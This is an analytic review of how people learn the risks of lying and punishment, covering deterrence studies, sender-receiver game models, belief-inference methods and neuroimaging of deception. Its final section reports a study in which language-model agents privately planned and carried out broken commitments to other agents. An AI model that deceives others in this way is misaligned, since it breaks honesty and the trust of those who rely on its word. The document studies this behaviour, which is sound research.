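Much of the evidence on this kind of learning comes from studies of crime and other rule-breaking. *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders* (Anwar and Loughran, 2011) models how people revise their perceived risk of being caught from their own experience of offending. Its data came from a project that used interviews and official records to follow 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years after their convictions. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) explains that each offender learns from the number of their arrests divided by the number of crimes they admit to, so one arrest for one crime is a stronger signal than one arrest for ten.

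Anwar and Loughran found that someone who commits one crime and is arrested raises their perceived chance of being caught by 6.3 percent, compared with someone who gets away with it. That is a small revision compared with the example above, where one lie leaves the estimate at 0.40 if it is fined and at 0.20 if it isn't. If the 6.3 means percentage points, the offenders learned like a sender whose starting estimate rests on about 15 imagined lies instead of four. If it means a relative increase, the starting estimate rests on about 64. Either way, a sender who started at 0.25 would still lie after one fine.

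Most of these offenders were not beginners, however, and the more experienced ones reacted less to an arrest, as the counting rule predicts. A first arrest may therefore deter someone more than a fifth, and a newcomer to lying is more likely to stop too soon than these averages suggest.

People also seem to generalise across types of crime. An arrest for an aggressive crime raised the perceived risk of arrest for crimes committed for money, though possibly by a little less than for aggressive crimes. By analogy, a sender who has been punished by one partner might expect more punishment from the next. The counting rule doesn't determine how much more, because it doesn't specify which earlier lies to count.

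Loughran and colleagues report that frequent offenders saw less risk and more reward in crime than occasional offenders, and these differences remained after 36 months. One-sided feedback could explain part of this, since people who think crime is very risky seldom test that belief. But the frequent offenders may have been better at avoiding arrest, in which case both groups could have been right about their own risk.

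The same project compared perceived risk with later offending. Among people who put the risk below 30%, those who perceived more risk did not offend less. Between 30% and 90%, offending fell steadily as perceived risk rose. Loughran and colleagues suggest that offenders don't find a threat credible until it passes some minimum. The rule for lying offers a simpler explanation. If lying is the better choice whenever r is below 0.375, raising r from 0.10 to 0.20 shouldn't change the decision.

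Loughran and colleagues also found that, among people who perceived a low risk, those with more uncertain perceptions were more easily deterred from crimes committed for money. This is harder to reconcile with the argument for exploratory lies, which implies that uncertainty should encourage lying because a sender who is unsure about r has more to learn from a test. They connect the finding with ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer a known risk to an unknown one. They measured uncertainty by how much a person's risk estimates varied from one crime to another, which is only a rough guide to how unsure the person felt about any one crime.

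### Frequent small penalties and rare large ones

Since r and F affect the decision only through their product, a fine of 8 on half of all lies should deter a sender as well as a fine of 80 on one lie in 20. But senders who learn from experience may judge the two policies very differently, because after ten lies, 60% of those facing the rare fine will never have paid it, compared with 0.1% of those facing the frequent one. Senders who compare only their payoffs so far will usually conclude that lying is profitable under the rare fine.

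A sender who counts could reach the opposite conclusion. If this sender starts with an estimate of 0.25 and knows that the fine is 80, they expect to lose 20 in fines per lie, so they never lie. Which policy deters more people therefore depends on how they learn and what they expect at the start.

In four studies led by Kinneret Teodorescu and described by the American Technion Society, 816 students and online participants repeatedly faced temptations to break a rule. They broke it less when inspections were frequent and fines were small than when inspections were rare and fines were large, even though the expected penalty was the same. This suggests that they gave more weight to the penalties they experienced than to the expected penalty.

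Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, found something similar outside the laboratory, using speed-camera records that covered more than a million cars over several years. After a ticket, the rate of speeding fell by a third and repeat offences fell by 70%, while a higher fine had a limited additional effect. Here too the feedback is one-sided, because a driver who keeps to the limit never learns how much speeding the camera tolerates.

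Severity mattered little among the young offenders either. Those sent to an institution had about 1.2 new arrests a year, compared with 0.63 for those on probation, but courts had sent the riskier offenders to institutions. When researchers compared offenders with similar backgrounds, the difference almost disappeared. Longer stays didn't reduce reoffending.

All this evidence is about offences in general. Lying to a partner differs in at least one important way, because whether a lie is punished can depend on whether the partner believes it. If the authorities investigate only when the receiver disbelieves the message, for instance, the sender can learn about q as well as r from a fine. The repeated lying experiments don't show how senders learn r from fines, because Zhang and colleagues' receivers could expose a lie but not fine the sender, and Hu's could only scold a sender on weak evidence.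 A direct test would hold the receiver's credulity fixed, fine lies at a fixed rate, and ask senders after each round how likely they thought a fine was. It would also have to keep asking after senders stop lying, since that is when a mistaken estimate can last.

### When honest senders can see the checks

Honest senders can learn about r if the receiver checks openly. The working paper *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a long relationship with open checks, such as that between a firm and its auditor. In each round, the sender privately chooses whether to tell the truth or deceive. The receiver either trusts the sender or pays C to check, and the sender sees which. A check always reveals what the sender did. In the basic version, a detected deception ends the relationship.

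The sender earns B by deceiving and nothing by telling the truth. A trusting receiver gets B from an honest sender and nothing from a deceiver, but doesn't notice the deception unless she checks.

Each player may be committed to one way of behaving. Let λ be the receiver's belief that the sender is a type that never deceives, and μ the sender's belief that the receiver is a type that always checks. Other senders deceive with probability σ, and other receivers check with probability ρ. The overall chance of a check is then

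p = μ + (1 − μ)ρ.

Since every checked deception is detected and punished, p is the sender's r. Both players revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

| What happens | Belief that the sender is honest (λ) | Belief that the receiver is vigilant (μ) |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver trusts | Stays the same | Falls to 0 |
| The receiver checks and finds the truth | Rises to λ/[λ + (1 − λ)(1 − σ)] | Rises to μ/[μ + (1 − μ)ρ] |
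| The receiver checks and finds a deception | Falls to 0 | The relationship ends |

Suppose the sender thinks there is a probability μ of 0.1 that the receiver is the vigilant type, who always checks, and a probability ρ of 0.2 that any other type of receiver checks. The overall probability of a check, p, is then 0.28. After one check, μ rises to 0.36, and if ρ stays the same, p rises to 0.49. If the receiver trusts the sender even once, μ falls to zero, because the vigilant type never trusts, and p falls to 0.20. No later check can restore the receiver's reputation for always checking. The sender learns just as much about the receiver by telling the truth as by deceiving.

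### What keeps the sender honest

Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of earning 1 in the next round. Let V be what the sender expects to earn from the next round on after passing a check, and V₀ the same amount after the receiver has trusted. Lukyanov's equation for the sender's payoffs implies that deceiving is worth

B + δ(1 − p)V₀

and telling the truth is worth

δpV + δ(1 − p)V₀.

The terms in V₀ cancel, so the sender is indifferent when

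B = δpV.

In the running game's terms, the sanction F is δV, the future payoff the sender loses when a check exposes a deception. In this equation, deception earns B even when the receiver checks, so credulity doesn't affect the immediate gain. The same is true in Madarász's audit game.

The sender can never earn more than B in a round, so V is at most B/(1 − δ). The sender is therefore willing to tell the truth only if p is at least (1 − δ)/δ. This minimum is 0.11 when the discount factor δ is 0.9, and 0.01 when it is 0.99. If δ is below 0.5, no amount of checking is enough.

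The real requirement is usually higher, because V reaches its maximum only if the sender can deceive in every later round without ever being checked. Honesty earns nothing in this model, so the sender can lose only the chance to deceive later. If p never changes, the sender gains nothing by waiting, because it will face the same gamble later for a payoff that is worth less. For example, if B is 10, δ is 0.9 and p stays at 0.28, V is about 28. Deceiving gains 10 now and reduces expected future earnings by only about 7. Lukyanov similarly finds that, in a version where neither player's actions are ever public, a sender who isn't committed to honesty prefers to deceive in every round.

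Checks therefore keep such a sender honest only if passing one leads to fewer checks later. The sender is again telling the truth to deceive more safely afterwards. Passing a check makes the receiver more confident that the sender is honest, which may lead her to check less. But it also makes the sender more confident that the receiver is vigilant, so the sender expects to profit less in the future.

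### How far the cutoffs hold

Lukyanov describes an equilibrium in which the receiver checks when λ is below a cutoff, and the sender deceives only when μ is below another. The payoffs in the paper don't fully support either cutoff, though both sound reasonable.

A sender who is certain that the receiver always checks should deceive immediately, because deceiving earns B and ends the relationship, while telling the truth only postpones the same B. With a discount factor of 0.9, immediate deception is the best choice whenever μ is above 0.99, but the sender's cutoff implies honesty in that range. This conflict would disappear for a sender who is certain if deception earned B only when the receiver trusts, as the paper's verbal definition of B suggests. The minimum p would then be 1 − δ, or 0.10 instead of 0.11.

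The receiver's cutoff has a different problem. Checking lowers her payoff by C but, in the payoffs as written, doesn't protect her from a deception in the same round, so she gains only if it raises her payoffs in later rounds. Lukyanov's proof that she checks less as λ rises relies on adding an immediate benefit from catching a deception. Without that benefit, it is clear only that she wouldn't check a sender she was certain was honest.

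The paper gives a different condition for the sender's indifference. Both the September and October 2025 versions state it as B = δp(V − V₀), which doesn't follow from the payoffs. Lukyanov then derives (1 − δ)/δ as the exact rate of checking needed, but the assumptions behind that result would make V twice the most the sender can earn, so the rate is valid only as a minimum.

The paper's claims about stakes and costs also conflict. In one place the honesty cutoff rises with C/B, and in another it rises with B and falls with C. If future payoffs stay the same, a higher C makes the receiver less willing to check. The effect of B is unsettled because B changes what both players expect to earn later.

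### Probation instead of termination

Lukyanov also considers a milder sanction, in which the receiver checks every message for T rounds and then returns to normal. The sender is assumed to earn nothing during those rounds, so being caught leaves a future worth δᵀV₀ instead of zero. The condition becomes

B = δp(V − δᵀV₀).

The table uses illustrative values: B is 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and V and V₀ are both 50.

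| Punishment after a detected deception | Chance of a check needed for indifference |
|---|---|
| 5 rounds of probation | 54% |
| 10 rounds | 34% |
| 20 rounds | 25% |
| The relationship ends | 22% |

Probation can therefore replace termination only if the receiver checks more often, at least while V and V₀ stay the same. Lukyanov claims that a finite punishment can produce the same cutoffs as termination, but the proof uses the misprinted condition for termination, which is really the condition for zero rounds of probation. As probation gets longer, the condition for probation approaches the correct one for termination.

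The model also assumes that λ returns to its earlier value when probation ends, as if the receiver had forgotten the deception. But a detected deception proves that the sender isn't the honest type, so λ should be zero from then on. A receiver who remembered might keep checking, which would make V₀ smaller and the punishment more severe.

One of the paper's predictions depends less on these details. The chance that the relationship ends in any round is

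p(1 − λ)σ.

If λ is 0.5 and σ is 0.4, raising p from 0.28 to 0.56 doubles this chance from 5.6% to 11.2%, as long as senders don't react immediately. Lukyanov therefore predicts that terminations will cluster after a surge in inspections. An observer who saw only the terminations could mistake the cluster for a surge in deception.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) avoids much of this complexity by treating trust as a state that the sender's reports directly raise or lower, rather than as the buyers' belief about the sender's type. The buyers don't act strategically, so the sender doesn't need to work out whether they are committed to checking.

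## Inferring the beliefs from observed choices

A researcher who sees a sender lie learns only that the sender preferred lying to telling the truth. The sender may have thought the receiver credulous or the risk of punishment small, or may simply not mind lying. In the running game, suppose a sender feels no guilt but expects to be fined 8 for one lie in four. This sender lies when q is above 0.60, and so does a sender who expects no punishment but has a lying cost of 2. Changing the fine would distinguish the two because it would shift only the first sender's threshold, while changing the stake would affect both thresholds equally.

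| | Threshold if r = 0.25 and c = 0 | Threshold if r = 0 and c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stake 10, fine 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Stake 20, fine 8 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Stake 10, fine 16 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

If both senders put q at 0.65, they both lie at a fine of 8, and only the second still lies at 16.

Even a researcher who knew the threshold would learn from a lie only that q was above it. According to Castillo, Cross and Freer, Manski (2002) showed in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games* that researchers can't identify people's decision rules separately from their beliefs. Experimenters often deal with this by assuming that participants' beliefs are correct. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* objects that participants would then have to know what the researcher is trying to find out, which is how common each type of person is. It proposes dropping the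 assumption and accepting a range of answers.

The running game shows how wide such a range can be. Suppose the stake is 10, there is no fine, and 60% of senders lie. Nobody with a lying cost above 10 would lie, even to a receiver who was certain to believe it, so the 60% who lied have a lower cost. The other 40% may have a higher cost, or they may have expected the receiver to disbelieve them. The share with a cost below 10 could therefore be anything from 60% to 100%.

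### Varying one payoff at a time

An experimenter can do better by fixing q, for example by telling senders what share of messages the receiver follows. Raising that share step by step shows where each sender starts to lie. If a sender switches at q₁ when the fine is F₁ and at q₂ when it is F₂, then

r = 2H(q₂ − q₁)/(F₂ − F₁) and c = 2H(q₁ − 1/2) − rF₁.

A sender who switches at 0.60 with a fine of 8 and at 0.65 with a fine of 16 has an r of 0.125 and a c of 1.

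The method assumes that nothing else changes with the fine. But a large fine may make lying seem more wrong, which raises c, or make people more reluctant to impose it, which lowers r. Senders may also dislike large losses out of proportion to their size. Suppose a fine of 16 feels three times as bad as a fine of 8 to the guiltless sender with r at 0.25. The sender's threshold then rises to 0.80 instead of 0.70, and the formulas give an r of 0.50 and a c of −2. The researcher could at least tell from the negative lying cost that something was wrong. For a sender with a real lying cost of 3, the same mistake would produce a c of 1, which looks plausible.

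Many people never switch between lying and telling the truth. In two of the three experiments in *More intelligent extraverts are more likely to deceive*, most participants either told the truth almost all the time or mostly deceived, with few in between. If someone lies at every level of credulity from 0.6 to 0.9, the experimenter learns only that the threshold above which they lie is below 0.6. Excluding such people makes the analysis easier, but the remaining sample overrepresents people who weigh up each lie.

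### Asking senders what they expect

The obvious alternative is to ask senders for q and pay them for accuracy. A common method pays €1 minus the squared difference between the sender's answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the receiver follows the message and 0 if she doesn't. A sender who believes q is 0.7 then expects to earn the most by answering 0.7.

| What the sender reports | Average payment |
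|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 cents |
| 0.7 | 79 cents |
| 1.0 | 70 cents |

The incentive is weak, however, because a sender who would rather not admit to expecting a lie to work can report 0.5 and lose only 4 cents on average. Some of the liars in Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues' experiment seem to have made excuses of this kind. Senders who are asked before they choose have less to excuse, but the question may prompt them to think about the receiver when they otherwise wouldn't have. An experimenter can check for this by asking half of the senders before they choose and half afterwards.

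Paying for accuracy can also distort the answer. A cautious sender who has just lied might report a low q as insurance, because a low q pays most if the lie fails. Paying at random for either the game or the guess, but never both, removes this motive.

Careless answers are a separate problem because they make beliefs look less important than they are, which may partly explain why beliefs seemed to matter so little in Vorsatz and colleagues' experiment. If half the variation in the students' guesses was noise, a one-standard-deviation change in their real beliefs would have an effect of about 9.5 percentage points instead of 6.7. That effect is still modest, so careless answers probably don't explain why so many of those students told the truth.

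The risk of punishment is harder to ask about. When a sender is honest, there is no outcome to compare r with, so the experimenter can't pay for its accuracy. The experimenter could instead ask how often other people's lies are fined, but a sender may expect to be luckier or more skilful than others.

### Fitting a learning model to a sequence of choices

Researchers can also infer beliefs from how choices change over many rounds. They assume a learning rule, such as error correction, and a formula that turns the current estimate into a probability of lying. A common choice is

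P(lie) = 1/(1 + e^(−sG)), with G = (2q − 1)H − rF − c.

G is the expected gain from lying instead of telling the truth, and s describes how reliably the sender takes the better option. A computer searches for the starting q, learning rate and other values that make the observed sequence of choices most probable.

Psychologists have used this method widely in trust games, where the player decides whether to rely on a partner. The model in *Effects of Direct Social Experience on Trust Decisions and Neural Reward Circuitry* multiplies the money at stake by the believed probability that the partner will reciprocate, and revises that probability by error correction. *The personality trait of behavioral inhibition modulates perceptions of moral character* applies a similar model to a game in which keeping the money earns $1 and sharing earns $1.50 if the partner reciprocates, so sharing is better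 when the believed probability is above two thirds. The model also uses each player's choices to estimate their starting belief about each partner.

A starting belief is easy to confuse with a lying cost. Suppose one sender starts with q at 0.55 and has a threshold of 0.60, and another starts at 0.65 with a threshold of 0.70. Both tell the truth at first. With a learning rate of 0.2, both start to lie after the receiver follows one message, and both stop if she goes against the next. But after ten rounds, the starting belief accounts for only 11% of the estimate. If the receiver follows 70% of messages, both senders have a q of about 0.7 on average, so the first lies in most rounds and the second in only about half. A long sequence can therefore separate explanations that fit a short one equally well.

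A longer experiment can't separate the perceived risk of punishment, r, from the moral cost of lying, c, if the fine F never changes, because only the sum rF + c affects the choices. The moral cost may also vary with the payoff. *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation* fitted one model in which cheating has a fixed moral cost, another in which the cost depends on the payoff, and mixtures of the two. If the cost grows with the payoff but the fitted model holds it fixed, the error has to bias some other parameter, which could make people appear to believe that large lies are more likely to fail.

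A separate measure of belief can help to catch such errors. *Trusting Wisely?*, a study of children in a repeated trust game, fitted learning models and asked the children afterwards how often each partner had shared, on a scale from "none of the time" to "all of the time". Because the children were asked only at the end, their answers can show whether they told the partners apart, but not whether the model estimated their beliefs correctly in a given round.

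### Testing the method on simulated senders

In a parameter-recovery test, the researcher simulates senders whose beliefs and costs are known, runs the fitting procedure on their choices, and checks whether it recovers the true values. For example, a simulated sender with r = 0.25, c = 0 and s = 1, facing a receiver known to follow 70% of messages, lies 88% of the time when the fine is 8 and half the time when it is 16. If the researcher uses only the fine of 8, r = 0 and c = 2 fit the choices just as well as the true values, so the procedure can predict every choice as well as possible and still return the wrong belief and cost.

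Using both fines solves this in principle, but the estimates may still be poor. With 25 rounds at each fine, the standard error is about 0.09 for r and 1.3 for c, even if the researcher already knows s. The errors have a correlation of about −0.97, so a fit that overestimates r nearly always underestimates c. If the researcher fitted a hundred identical senders this way, it would look as if people who fear punishment more mind lying less.

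A recovery test can also suggest a better design. Here, adding 25 rounds with no fine and a receiver who follows only half of the messages would reduce the standard error of c to about 0.4. The truth and a lie would earn the same in these rounds, so any preference for the truth would measure c directly. Removing the fine alone would hardly help, because the sender would lie 98% of the time and leave little variation to measure.

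Passing the test doesn't show that people follow the model, because the simulated senders follow it by construction. A researcher can partly check this by simulating senders who use a different rule, such as reward learning, and seeing whether the procedure can be used to identify them, but this covers only the rules the researcher has thought of.

### Looking for the components in the brain

Brain scans might avoid these problems by measuring the parts of the decision separately. Jenkins, Zhu and Hsu (2016), in *Cognitive neuroscience of honesty and deception*, propose a programme for doing this with sender-receiver games, which they call signalling games. They divide the sender's task into understanding the situation, forming beliefs about each message's results, valuing those results, and choosing a message. In this report's notation, q and r belong to the beliefs, and H, F and c to the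 values.

Much of the earlier research told participants when to lie. Jenkins and colleagues object that this removes the sender's motives, and that interrogation tasks also make the participant both receive and send messages. The earlier studies often found more activity during lies in prefrontal regions associated with self-control, and many researchers concluded that lying takes more effort than honesty. But *Damage To Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Affects Tradeoffs Between Honesty And Self-Interest* (Zhu, Jenkins and colleagues, 2014) reported that patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex were more willing to lie for money in signalling games where people chose freely. Jenkins and colleagues take this as evidence that people need self-control to be honest when lying pays. The damage may instead have made the patients mind lying less, which would lead to the same choices.

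Jenkins and colleagues suggest that lie detectors could also look for one component at a time, such as an accused stockbroker's knowledge that the stock was bad, anticipation of exposure, or feeling of conflict between two responses. However, they list the unpleasantness of lying (c) together with the consequences of being caught (F), so even a detector that worked as described would not separate the two.

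Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context*, repeated Volz and colleagues' experiment and again found more activity around the temporo-parietal junction when people meant to deceive, whether with false messages or true ones. The extra activity could come from deception itself or from something that accompanies it, such as choosing selfishly.

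Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, tested this with two games that had the same payoffs. In one, the sender told the receiver, truthfully or not, which option would earn her more money. In the other, the sender said only "I prefer that you choose option A" (or B). Lee and colleagues told senders that receivers follow such messages 78% of the time, and used that probability to determine the payments. This fixed q at 0.78 for anyone who believed the instructions. Senders recommended the selfish option 54.6% of the time when doing so required a lie and 61.9% when it didn't.

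Lee and colleagues analyzed 33 of the 40 participants, excluding seven who made nearly the same choice every time. They trained a predictor on the brain activity of 32 people and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each participant. It was 78.8% accurate at identifying which of two averaged images from the same person came from lying. But it was also 69.7% accurate at separating selfish from generous recommendations in the game without lies, and the two rates did not differ significantly. It did no better than chance at separating lies from merely selfish recommendations.

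They then corrected the predictor. Let b be the weights it gives to different parts of the brain, and let C be the pattern of activity that goes with selfish choices in the game without lies. The corrected weights are

b − k[(C·b)/(C·C)]C,

which removes the part of b that points in the same direction as C. They chose k so that the predictor could no longer identify selfishness. On single choices, the original predictor ranked a random lie above a random truth 56.6% of the time, and the corrected one managed 56.0%. It also ranked lies above selfish recommendations 53.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

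So some of the signal seemed specific to the game with lies, but it is far too weak for judging an individual message. Lee and colleagues add that it may reflect the effort of checking whether a message is true, which only that game required. It can't measure r, because nobody punished lies. The instructions fixed q, so the signal also provides little evidence about how people estimate credulity.

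### Agents that write down their plans

Language models can leave a written plan from before they lie, which human senders rarely do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Afterwards the agents saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The table shows how often agents broke their announced commitments when all five used the same model.

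| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Going to a bar that is fun only when under half attend | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Fishing from a lake that can collapse | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Needing one volunteer | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Paying into a shared pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Earning according to the group's lowest effort | 15.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

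In the games where agents broke commitments most often, they had usually written in their plans that they intended to. In the bill-splitting game, more than 96% of the GPT agents' choices followed a plan to say one thing and do another. In the volunteer game, only 4.5% of their broken commitments followed such a plan. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the choice. The prompts also showed each agent its plan again before it acted, which may have encouraged it to follow through.

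An intention to break a commitment does not measure q or r. Shi and colleagues did not ask the agents how likely the others were to believe an announcement or to retaliate. The trust ratings measure whether a partner keeps its word, not whether it believes other agents. No rule imposed a sanction for breaking a commitment, so there was no fixed F to vary.

The bill-splitting game shows that the rate of broken commitments reveals little about motives. Each agent earns more by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others do, but all five do better if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT agents ordered the expensive dish every time and earned 2 each. Llama agents broke their word about as often, but in a way that helped the group. They announced the expensive dish, then nearly always ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99.

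When Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent among four Claude agents in this game, it earned 0.02 per round on average while the others earned 2.62. They attribute the gap to Llama treating announcements as binding while Claude treats them as cheap talk, which would make Llama a credulous receiver in the rule's terms. But Llama agents also ordered the cheap dish after other Llama agents had announced the expensive one, so they may prefer the cheap dish. Shi and colleagues' measure of compliance also fits their explanation poorly. When the Llama agent announced first, its orders matched the Claude agents' announcements 55% of the time, while the Claude agents' orders matched its announcements 80% of the time.

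Shi and colleagues suggest testing penalties for broken announcements. The experiment would come much closer to measuring q and r if researchers varied the size of the penalty and asked each agent beforehand how the others would respond to each possible announcement.
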